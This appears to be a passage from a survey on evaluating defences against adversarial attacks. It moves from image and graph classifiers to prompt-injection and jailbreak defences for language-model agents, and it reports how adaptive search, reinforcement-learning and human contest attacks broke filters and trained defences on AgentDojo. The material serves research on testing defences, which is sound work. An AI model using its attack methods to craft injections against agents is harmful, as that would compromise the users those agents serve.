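In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) used an attack called SPSA, which needs no gradients. It picks a random direction, measures the loss a short distance to either side of the current picture, and uses the difference to estimate the slope. It averages these estimates over many directions, then takes a step. Because the two points lie some distance apart, the method can still work on models that use operations like rounding.

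They used SPSA against JPEG compression and PixelDefend, a defence that adjusts a picture until it looks more typical of the training data. They attacked the denoiser, a network trained to remove harmful changes, by running ordinary PGD on the denoiser and classifier together. Against random resizing, they averaged over the randomness.

| Robust accuracy | Data and budget | Re-run of the original test | Stronger attack |
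|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | under 10% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | just under 47% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | about 1% |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% |

Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked pictures, was the exception. SPSA alone left the model with 51% accuracy, making it a weaker attack than PGD here. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. Uesato and colleagues had predicted this because adversarial training adds no component that would obviously disturb gradients.

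The denoiser had won a competition at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, by withstanding more than 100 attacks. That result is still valid, because the competition's rules gave attackers no knowledge of the defence. But the denoiser's "white-box" test was flawed, because its attack images were generated using the undefended classifier. The same defence can score 75% on that test and 0% when the attacker takes the denoiser into account.

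Athalye and colleagues reached similar conclusions at about the same time. They examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, another leading conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on spoiled gradients. The new attacks stayed within each paper's own threat model and defeated six of those seven completely and one partially.

One of the six was thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to bring this down to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved alone. The model did worse with the encoding because it had trained against a weak attack and learned to withstand only that one. The original paper contained a warning sign, since its black-box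 attack cut accuracy to 67% while its white-box attack, which should have been stronger, left it at 80%.

For PixelDefend under weak attacks, Athalye and colleagues quote a claimed accuracy of 46%, while Uesato and colleagues measured 75% in their re-run. Under fitted attacks, the two groups' results nearly agree, at 9% and under 10%. Both groups also report 47% for adversarial training. For these two defences, at least, the fitted attacks gave more consistent results across laboratories than the weak ones did.

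By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. To examine whether this had solved the problem, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and greatly reduced the accuracy of every one. For each defence they read the paper and code, guessed where the weak point was, wrote the simplest loss that would target it, ran the attack, and revised their guess.

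One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. This makes its output jump when the input changes slightly, which its inventors intended as protection against gradient attacks. They reported 50.0% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained version. Running PGD for 400 steps rather than 40 found harmful changes only by luck. Tramèr and colleagues then averaged the slope over 20,000 random perturbations around each picture. This smoothed out the jumps and cut accuracy to 0.16%.

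The Odds Are Odd, a method for detecting attacked pictures, failed for a different reason. It adds random noise to a picture and checks whether the class scores shift more than they would for an ordinary picture. Its developers accounted for this randomness by testing it with EOT, and still reported a detection rate of 71.4%. But their attack pushed the classifier towards extreme confidence in the wrong answer, which is one of the things the detector picks up. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each picture until its class scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. The simpler version of the detector then caught 17% of the attacks, and the version that needs more computation caught 10%. Once they added EOT to this objective, the detector caught none.

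Both attacks were adaptive, so a benchmark that records only whether a defence has faced an adaptive attack would have given this defence full marks. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defence papers reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. They concluded in 2020 that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. AutoAdvExBench, a later benchmark, tests that conclusion with language models.

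The thirteen defences were chosen to illustrate different ideas, so they cannot be used to estimate how many others would fail. However, they were chosen before any were attacked, and the paper reports all of them. The developers of twelve defences acknowledged that the attack worked, and the developers of the other did not reply.

### The dispute over DeepSec

In 2019 a group led by Ling presented DeepSec, a platform that ran many published attacks against many published defences in a single framework. People who wanted comparable results had been asking for such a platform. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DeepSec Platform for Security Analysis*, argued that DeepSec's results were badly misleading.

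Carlini's main objection was that DeepSec created its attack images on an undefended model and used the same images against every defence. DeepSec called this a white-box test. Carlini considered it a black-box test in which the attacker could not even send queries, so it could measure only whether attacks carry over from one model to another. He compared it to judging one cipher by a code-breaking method tailored to a different cipher.

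He also objected to averaging results across attacks. Suppose three attacks each fool a defence on 30 of 100 images, with no overlap between the three sets. The average robust accuracy is 70%, but an attacker who tries all three fools the defence on 90 images, leaving it with 10%. Athalye and colleagues had already recommended scoring each image by the best attack against it. DeepSec averaged over attacks, and even over threat models that measure distance differently, so its figure does not describe any attacker's behaviour.

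Carlini's remaining complaints are about how DeepSec carried out its tests. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, DeepSec reported a 30.4% success rate for the one-step panda attack, while his own implementation reached 66% against the same model. DeepSec's version of adversarial training used too small a network and trained for 20 passes through the data when it needed 83. DeepSec then ranked this method below a weaker form of adversarial training, contrary to earlier results. One attack also appeared stronger than its improved version because DeepSec measured the two on different sets of pictures. It calculated the older attack's 39% from 134 pictures that had already fooled the undefended model, and the improved attack's 16.3% from all 1,000.

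Most of these faults made defences look stronger, although DeepSec's very large perturbation budgets made them look weaker. Carlini accepted that some of the results could be used as evidence of how well attacks transfer. Uniform settings could therefore still produce a real measurement, but not of what DeepSec was described as measuring.

A rival benchmark, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), was designed to avoid these faults. It used the original developers' code and trained models, covered a wider range of threat models, and reported curves instead of averages. But running more attacks correctly did not guarantee that they were strong enough. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that in a few cases the 2019 benchmark reported higher robustness for defences than their own papers had.

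### RobustBench: fixed attacks with entry rules

Croce and colleagues designed RobustBench as a compromise. An earlier site, RobustML, had relied entirely on outside researchers to attack the defences it listed, and too few did. RobustBench therefore runs the same strong attacks on every model, accepts only models on which those attacks should be reliable, and corrects a model's score if somebody finds a better attack.

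The fixed part is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence:

1. PGD with a step size that adjusts itself, using the standard loss.
2. The same method with a loss that is unaffected when a model scales all its class scores up or down.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a particular wrong answer.
4. Square Attack, a black-box method based on random search.

Each of the four attacks runs only on the images for which the previous ones failed. An image counts as robust if all four fail, so the benchmark doesn't average results across attacks as DeepSec did. None of the attacks needs tuning for a particular model, so the benchmark's operators don't have to make choices that could favour one defence.

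Three rules decide which models can enter.

| Rule | Example of a defence it keeps out | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients must generally be non-zero | Thermometer encoding | Gradient attacks fail, gradient-free ones are usually weaker, and BPDA is hard to standardise |
| The same input must always give the same output | Random resizing | EOT may not be enough, and robust accuracy needs a different definition if answers vary |
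| No optimisation loop while classifying | PixelDefend | Computing gradients through the loop is very difficult or expensive |

These rules would have excluded most of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke, but they would also exclude a good defence that used the same techniques. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can improve robustness and that some methods of proving robustness depend on it. They accept that the rules may bias the leaderboard, and say they will relax them if reliable standard tests become available. Until then, researchers cannot use the leaderboard to compare adversarial training with randomised defences or with those that clean the input. When Croce and colleagues wrote, its best entries were all variants of adversarial training, perhaps partly because of the entry rules.

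AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of a model that satisfies the rules, so RobustBench checks for one of the warning signs automatically. If Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points below the gradient attacks' result, the entry is flagged as potentially unreliable. The idea came from a k-Winners-Take-All model. Its paper reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and restarting Square Attack 30 times reduced it to 7.40%.

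The leaderboard ranks models by "best known" robust accuracy, which is the lowest result from any accepted evaluation, and shows the AutoAttack score next to it.

### What later attacks did to the leaderboard

In April 2026, RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 leaderboard listed 98 defended models, all tested at the customary budget of 8/255, which some critics consider too large. The top model had a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The original form of PGD adversarial training, which had scored 47% in the 2018 re-tests, was listed at 44.04%. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose, also counted 98 models, all published between 2018 and 2024. The leaderboard therefore had no defences from 2025 or 2026. It doesn't date its corrections, so it is unclear whether any were made in those years.

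Attacks other than AutoAttack had lowered the scores of 16 of the 98 models, 12 of them by less than 0.4 points. On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-100, a newer general-purpose attack called MALT lowered the scores of two entries by 0.01 and 0.06 points. These results suggest that AutoAttack is accurate for most models that meet the entry rules, though an unchanged score may mean that nobody has tried very hard to lower it.

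Apart from k-Winners-Take-All, the larger corrections affect models that add a component to an existing adversarially trained network. MeanSparse flattens small variations in the network's internal features after training. The Neural ODE defence adds a block that is supposed to pull disturbed inputs back to a stable state.

| Robust accuracy (%) | Original network, best known | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known |
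|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |
| Neural ODE on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

Each addition seemed to improve the original network under AutoAttack, but scored below it under a better attack. Without the better attacks, MeanSparse would rank first on both leaderboards, and the Neural ODE model would rank fifth on CIFAR-10 instead of sixteenth. These attacks were simple. The one against MeanSparse combined AutoAttack's own PGD methods with BPDA, and the one against the Neural ODE model was AutoAttack with some extra pictures prepared on the original network.

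The flag caught the Neural ODE model and k-Winners-Take-All but missed MeanSparse, whose scores were 2 to 3 points too high. An error of that size can change which model comes first on a leaderboard whose top four are within 2.7 points of each other, though it would have mattered little in the 2018 re-tests, where several defences lost 35 points or more. A benchmark built on fixed attacks is therefore least dependable at the top, where a new defence needs to beat the previous best by only a point or so. The most useful addition would be an attack fitted to each of the few highest entries.

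### Graph classifiers: is a fully informed attacker realistic?

Graph research was slower to adopt adaptive attacks. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, sorted 49 published defences by method and found that almost none had been tested against an adaptive attack. They picked seven before running any experiments, usually the most cited of each kind. They tuned each one to be as robust as possible without losing ordinary accuracy, so that poor settings would not explain a failure.

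They compared two ways of testing these defences on two citation networks, Cora ML and Citeseer. In the non-adaptive test, they prepared an attack on an undefended graph convolutional network (GCN) and transferred it to the defence. In the adaptive test, the attacker knew everything about the model, the data and the defence.

SVD-GCN shows what adapting an attack involves. This defence replaces the graph with a simplified version that keeps the broad pattern of links and discards detail. A standard attack uses up its allowed changes on false links that the simplification then removes, and the gradients through this step are unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced the step with a weight for each possible link, which estimates how well that link would survive. They used this substitute only to find the attack, and measured success on the complete defence. On Cora ML, changing 2% of the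 links reduced accuracy to below 24%. A first working attack took about three days to develop for SVD-GCN and half an hour for Jaccard-GCN, which deletes links between dissimilar nodes.

To summarise results over many budgets, they plotted accuracy against the number of changed links. For attacks on the whole graph, they measured the area between this curve and the accuracy of a model that ignores links. Below that accuracy, a user would do better with the model that ignores links. Adaptive attacks reduced these scores by 40% on average. Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others made little difference. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some advantage in some settings.

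Mujkanovic and colleagues say published robustness was about 40% too optimistic. However, they compared against their own non-adaptive attacks, which they expect to be slightly stronger than the usual ones when the target is the whole graph. A 40% fall means the earlier scores were about two-thirds higher than the corrected ones.

Three years later, in their 2026 benchmark, Ngo and colleagues cite this work and its warning that graph researchers had ignored a lesson from image research. But they left out fully adaptive attacks because they wanted to test attacks and defences under practical conditions, in which neither side knows the other's model or strategy. Their attacker does have the training data and labels. They also included a version of one attack, PR-BCD, optimised directly against the defended model, and report that it did only marginally better or worse than the ordinary version.

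That comparison is weak evidence that adaptation makes little difference. Running a standard gradient attack on a defended model is only the first step of an adaptive attack, and that step fails when the defence makes gradients uninformative. Mujkanovic and colleagues had to replace or remove components, change the loss and retune the attack before they could break several of the defences they tested.

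The objection that full knowledge is unrealistic is harder to dismiss. Mujkanovic and colleagues accept that a real attacker is unlikely to know everything about the model and data, which makes non-adaptive attacks relevant to security. They still argue for assuming full knowledge, because a defence that survives such an attacker probably has few weaknesses left to find, which spares its users an arms race. They also put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a defence. Athalye and colleagues take a middle position that the attacker should at least know the model's architecture and training method and be able to send queries.

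How much attackers know also depends on the application. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, notes that opponents actively adapt in fraud detection and security, while robustness may be a more theoretical concern elsewhere. It adds that many graph attacks assume the attacker can rewrite any link, which real attackers may not be able to do. Ngo and colleagues mention financial networks among their first examples of uses, and the assumption that an attacker never learns about the defence looks doubtful there. Limiting which links an attacker can change would be easier to justify.

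A defence may not be much safer when the attacker doesn't know which one is in use. When Mujkanovic and colleagues transferred their attacks from one defence to another, the attack made for a given defence was the strongest in 15 of 16 cases. But many defences were also vulnerable to attacks made for other defences, especially ProGNN. An attacker could therefore prepare attacks against several published defences and try them all. Mujkanovic and colleagues released their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences. A defence that fails on them is not robust in the worst case, but passing is only weak evidence of robustness, since SVD-GCN would have passed part of the test if the graphs made for it had been left out.

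The two studies can therefore disagree about the same defence without either being wrong. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, GNNGuard cut the success rate of the best single-link attack on Cora from 32% to about 8%. In the earlier study, which used different data and budgets, only two defences kept an advantage under adaptive attack, and GNNGuard was not one of them. A company choosing a defence against unsophisticated attackers could reasonably rely on the more favourable result, but that result does not justify calling GNNGuard robust to any attacker within a given budget.

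## Fixed attacks or attacks fitted to each defence: language models and agents

Most work on defending language models came after the 2018 to 2020 re-tests of image-model defences, yet much of it again used attacks that were not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that adaptive testing of language-model defences was in a worse state than image research had been a decade earlier. Researchers and AI developers have since run many more adaptive tests, though one group argued in October 2026 that static tests can be used to answer a separate, legitimate question.

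### Why a defence can pass the published tests

Many researchers test a defence with prompts that once worked against an older model. AgentDojo, a popular benchmark for prompt injection, includes such attacks. An agent carries out tasks such as handling messages or booking travel in a simulated environment, and the benchmark inserts a stock injection into the data that the agent's tools return. Researchers use HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, in a similar way for jailbreaks.

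Other researchers run a general-purpose optimiser to search for a working prompt, but they don't adapt it to the defence and give it little computing time. One well-known gradient attack takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, about 256,000 in all, to tune a suffix of 20 tokens. A failed run with little computing time is therefore weak evidence that the defence works. Image researchers had PGD, which takes little compute and finds harmful changes far better than any person could. Nobody has an equally dependable method for text, where a small change in wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably.

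Developers of a defence can also see the fixed prompts, and often train on similar ones. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well such training carries over to other attacks. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to resist six old types of injection. The training helped little against attacks outside that set. Five other old types succeeded 26% of the time, down from 33% before training, and an adaptive search succeeded 50% of the time, down from 57.5%.

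A static score also depends on which old prompts the benchmark includes. When He and colleagues put PromptGuard, an injection filter, in front of the same model, it stopped two of the five types of injection completely, but another type still succeeded 31% of the time. They think most defences judge whether text resembles a known injection, so an attacker can evade them by rewording the injection.

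### Twelve defences re-tested

The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked are of four kinds.

- Prompting defences change the text around the user's request. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds an optimised instruction against jailbreaks.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model itself on examples of attacks.
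- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters, in which a separate model flags suspicious text.
- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel checks whether an input distracts a model from a hidden test task. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for tool calls that recur.

The attackers were also of four kinds: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, search guided by a language model, and people. Nasr and colleagues used gradients against only one defence, RPO, because they consider gradient attacks on text unreliable. They sometimes added a second benchmark to a defence's original one.

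Eight of the twelve defences were tested against the search attack on 80 AgentDojo cases. The table compares this attack with AgentDojo's standard static attack. It lists MetaSecAlign as a model, and the other defences were also run on it.

| Attack success (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | MetaSecAlign, static | MetaSecAlign, search | GPT-5 Mini, search | User tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) |
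|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 30 | 100 | 5 | 96 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 1 | 99 | 47 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 4 | 99 | 69 | 73 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 6 | 94 | 81 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 4 | 95 | 75 | 72 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 64 | 49 | 39 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 4 | 82 | 56 | 59 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 84 | 71 | 58 |

MetaSecAlign's developers reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo. The rate was similar in the re-run, at 5%, but the search raised it to 96%. Reinforcement learning attacks had a success rate of 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, and they succeeded in every StruQ case tried. Data Sentinel's developers reported almost no missed attacks, but the adaptive attacker got the model to do a different task from the one assigned with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

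The paper's headline figures for Spotlighting, from about 1% to over 95%, need careful reading because the 1% comes from running Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, which already resisted the static attack. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so even the weak test showed that the defence added almost no protection there.

On GPT-5 Mini the static attack never succeeded, with or without a defence, so it could not be used to distinguish a good defence from a useless one. The search succeeded 75% of the time with no defence and 47% with Spotlighting, a gap too wide to be chance in a sample of 80 cases. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless conclude that prompting defences make a model no more robust than having no defence, which fits their other models better than this one. They expect a larger search budget to break GPT-5 Mini too, but they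 ran the search only once per case, and its results vary a good deal between runs.

PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 71%, but the agent then completed only 39% of its users' tasks, down from 74%. Some of that resistance may come from the agent doing less.

Adaptation can mean searching with feedback from the defended system or using knowledge of the defence, and the MELON results help to separate the two. On Llama-3.3 70B, the static attack succeeded 23% of the time. A search with feedback but no information about MELON reached 76%, and one that also had a full description of MELON reached 95%. Most of the rise came from repeated attempts guided by feedback, which a benchmark can automate more easily than expert study of each defence.

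Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these numbers. The warning applies even to the table above, because the search received confidence scores from the filters, and the Protect AI results leave out goals that the filter happened to make impossible. Spotlighting has the lowest search success of any defence on GPT-5 Mini and the highest on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The selection also left out defences such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted data. The search would certainly have failed against them in most of the chosen scenarios, because the injected text can't alter the plan. Nasr and colleagues object that such defences suit only a limited set of tasks. Still, their result applies to defences that leave the model free to act on what it reads, and it shouldn't be generalised to every known defence.

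### People as attackers

For the human attacks, Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 participants beat all 40 challenges. Each challenge paired a user's task with an attacker's goal from AgentDojo. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls but did not know a defence might be present.

The contest and the search attack shared 29 scenarios. Together, the contestants succeeded in all 29, while a single run of the search succeeded in 69%, with up to 800 queries per scenario. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues think several independent search runs would have done significantly better. Their result supports opening a defence to a large, motivated group, but it doesn't show that a typical person beats an automated attacker.

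Contests are much worse at measuring a success rate. With PromptGuard in place, 23.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, compared with 9.3% without it. A filter that only blocks text can hardly make attacks easier, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how they used their attempts. Participants' skill varied widely, and the rules rewarded short prompts, which encouraged people to keep varying an attack that had already worked. It is safer to use a contest to learn whether anyone succeeded and to collect the successful attacks for study.

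Those attacks become static when researchers replay them on a newer model. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that attacks transferred from the Gray Swan Arena, a public contest, succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. They suggest that human red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, may be nearing saturation. But the people who wrote the replayed attacks were working against other models, so the low success rates don't show how well they would do with direct access to the new ones.

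### A smaller gap in a later study

He and colleagues tested seven of the same defences in June 2026 on two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each defence they compared the best of five static attacks with the best of six adaptive ones. With the adaptive attacks, the average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on Qwen3-4B and from about 12.4% to 23.9% on Llama-3.1-8B. The rate nearly doubled on both models but stayed far below the 90% and more reached in the 2025 tests.

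| Highest attack success (%) | Qwen3-4B, static | Qwen3-4B, adaptive | Llama-3.1-8B, static | Llama-3.1-8B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.2 | 57.5 | 30.5 | 35.0 |
| Spotlighting | 45.7 | 52.5 | 19.3 | 20.0 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25.5 | 27.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| PromptGuard | 31.2 | 57.5 | 15.7 | 25.0 |
| PIGuard | 5.7 | 50.0 | 3.1 | 35.0 |
| Data Sentinel | 33.6 | 50.0 | 23.1 | 25.0 |
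| MELON | 6.0 | 30.0 | 6.4 | 32.5 |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5 | 25.0 | 9.3 | 20.0 |

The averages don't show how much the defences differed. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign looked best in the static test on Qwen3-4B, but adaptive attacks raised their figures by 20 to 44 points. The figures for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching hardly changed, partly because both had already done badly against the static attacks.

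The gap is smaller partly because the static test was harder. Nasr and colleagues' AgentDojo comparison used one stock template, while He and colleagues took the strongest of five attacks. In He and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B, what appears to be the same template has an average success rate of only about 14%. With that template as the static baseline, the gap would be 28 points instead of 20.

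The adaptive attackers were also weaker. He and colleagues ran their search with a 4-billion-parameter attacker model and up to 200 attempts per case, while Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro and up to 800. The number of attempts probably mattered less than the model, because the 2025 search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

The results on undefended models support this explanation. The best adaptive attack succeeded only 57.5% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 35% on Llama-3.1-8B, while the 2025 search reached 100% on two of its undefended models. Small agents' limited ability to carry out the attacker's task can explain only a little of this difference, because Llama-3.3 70B completed just 57% of its users' tasks in the 2025 tests and the search still succeeded against it every time. The undefended rates also help in interpreting the defended ones. The 35% success rate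 against PIGuard on Llama-3.1-8B, for example, equals the rate with no defence.

The choice of test cases biased the comparison in the opposite direction. He and colleagues measured static success on 420 cases but, to save computing time, ran the adaptive attacks on only 40. They picked cases in which a static attack had already succeeded against the undefended model, so the adaptive figures come from easier targets. Without static results for the same 40 cases, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from adaptation. With only 40 cases, each one also changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points, and a 50% result has a standard error of about 8 points.

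A benchmark designer can't estimate a defence's score against adaptive attacks by subtracting a standard amount from its score against fixed ones, because the gap between the two depends on the attacker and the test cases at least as much as on the defence.

The same problem affects RETA, the defence proposed by He and colleagues, which trains a model to check that each action follows from the user's request. All six adaptive attacks had success rates below 10% against it, with the search highest at 7.5% on Qwen3-4B. RETA did much better than any of the other defences under the same attacks, but a stronger attacker might well succeed more often.

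Automated attackers can also become repetitive. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the variety of prompts in three runs of an adaptive attacker fell by 37% to 39% by the twelfth round, although the attacker's success stayed above its starting level. Changes in prompt length caused part of the drop. A defence that survives many prompts from such an attacker may therefore have faced only a few types of attack.

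### The case for a static threat model

In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) defend testing only against static attacks. Their method trains a model to respond to a conversation containing an injection as it would have responded without one. On Google's Gemma 4 12B, it cut the success rate of static attacks on AgentDojo from 39.5% to 1.0%, while the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 84.5% to 83.5%.

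Their threat model covers attackers who choose the injected text independently of the defended model. They argue that an adaptive attacker has an extra capability, so testing against one answers a different question. They tried PISmith, an adaptive method based on reinforcement learning, but in most configurations it received no reward, so it had nothing to learn from. They do not count this in their favour, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness", and they call robustness to adaptive attacks an open question.

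They are right about the failed run, and other researchers could apply the same caution to their own low scores. One useful check is to run the attack on an undefended model as well. He et al. did this with PISmith, which succeeded 25% of the time on undefended Qwen3-4B and 2.5% of the time with RETA. The attack worked in that set-up, so the lower rate with RETA is some evidence for the defence.

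The threat model also reasonably describes some real attackers. A person who plants text on a public web page may not know which agent will read it and may never see what the agent does. By the rule Carlini and colleagues set for attack papers, a successful adaptive attack would be a useful finding but would not refute RAISED's claim.

This threat model covers much more than the tests do. It allows any text that the attacker chose without regard to the defended model, including newly written attacks and attacks optimised on another model. AgentDojo and the two similar benchmarks used for RAISED contain only samples of such text. Researchers could run a harder test within the stated threat model, for instance by preparing attacks on several undefended models and transferring them to the defended one.

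The static results are also a poor guide to how the defences would perform outside the static test. Dhouib and colleagues compare RAISED with SecAlign++, which comes from the same paper as MetaSecAlign and scored 1.1% on AgentDojo with the same Gemma model. MetaSecAlign had looked almost as good in its own static test before the search reached 96%. A difference of 0.1 points is too small to show whether RAISED is sturdier.

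Static tests have the practical advantage that they take little enough computation to repeat. Dhouib and colleagues ran the training for each trained defence three times and tested the results on fifteen benchmarks of ordinary ability as well as the three injection benchmarks. On AgentDyn, where tasks sometimes require the agent to follow legitimate instructions in outside material, SecAlign++ cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 61.7% to 45.6%, while RAISED kept it at 60.0%. That finding about side effects doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. Static attacks can also still expose a weak model. On AgentDyn, they succeeded 53.4% of the time against undefended Gemma, but only 4.2% of the time against undefended Qwen3.8-27B.

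### When the adaptive attack scores lower

Adaptive attacks do not always succeed more often than standard ones. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) evaluates Progent, a defence that works outside the model. The standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time with no defence and 4.2% with Progent, while a handmade adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time against Progent. The paper treats the contrast with defences inside the model as suggestive, which seems right given that it rests on a single handmade attack. An adaptive attacker can also use the standard attack, so 4.2% is the better estimate of how often such an attacker would succeed.

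The same anomaly can arise in the benchmark *AutoDojo* (2026) because its search starts from known attacks but must return a newly written one, which may succeed less often than the attacks it started from. Scoring each case by the most successful attack, static or adaptive, would remove the anomaly. RobustBench already does this for the four attacks it runs on images.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) also supports placing protection outside the model. It tested nine defended configurations against an attacker that revised its methods over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a filter in the application's code, which checked each response before the user received it, prevented all leaks across 15,000 attacks. The task probably favoured the filter, because software can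 search a response for a known secret far more easily than it can judge whether an agent's action serves its user.

### Adaptive tests in 2026

By late 2026, static attacks had become nearly useless for telling the strongest models apart. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested four families of automated jailbreak on three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1), using 7,826 harmful requests. Attacks that disguised the request in a fixed way almost always failed, and most of the successes came from attacks that revised their prompts in response to the model.

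Adaptive attacks also go out of date. Most researchers keep their attackers private for fear of misuse, and Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind could obtain the code for only one. It rarely succeeded even against the previous generation of models. They then built a stronger attacker, in which many agents search for injections together and share notes. It succeeded against models that had seemed robust on public benchmarks, and every target was easier to attack when the attacking model was more capable. A benchmark that adopts one adaptive attacker and never replaces it will eventually have the same weakness as a static set of attacks.

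Their 100 scenarios also differ from AgentDojo's in the attacker's goal, which is a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's vital signs during a conversation about tutoring. A model that has accepted an injected instruction as genuine may still refuse a harmful action because it recognises the harm. Tests with harmless goals measure whether the model accepts injected instructions, so results from the two kinds of test aren't interchangeable.

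AI developers now report tests with both old and new attacks. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, then ran new attacks with its latest automated attackers. The old jailbreaks are well suited to checking that repaired weaknesses have not returned. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which reports the model's safety tests, has separate sections on red-teaming by outsiders, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, in which people attack the system for rewards.

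Attack success rates can differ greatly between uses of the same model. VentureBeat reports figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, in which an injection attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards, and even with them the success rate reached 57.1% by the 200th attempt. A company planning to use the model in one of these settings would learn little from an average over both.

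A developer's models are easier to compare with each other when it keeps its test the same. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive injection attacks in coding, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Comparisons between developers are much less reliable, because each chooses its own scenarios and attackers. If two models were equally robust, the one tested against the better attacker would get the worse score.

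## How much access the attacker gets

The adaptive attackers in the re-tests above could read a model's parameters or query the defended system hundreds of times. Many real attackers can do neither. Removing that access usually raises measured robustness.

### Levels of access

The term "black-box" covers several quite different restrictions. *SoK*, a survey by Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), sorted 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers into four levels by what the attacker can learn from the victim model. The table puts white-box access above these four levels.

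| Level | What the attacker sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internals (white-box) | Parameters and gradients | A model that anyone can download |
| All scores | The model's confidence in every class | A model on the attacker's own machine, with encrypted parameters |
| Top scores | Confidence in the few likeliest classes | Google's Cloud Vision service |
| Final output only | One label | A face-recognition tool that answers "match" or "no match" |
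| None | Nothing before the real attempt | Malware written to get past a stranger's virus scanner |

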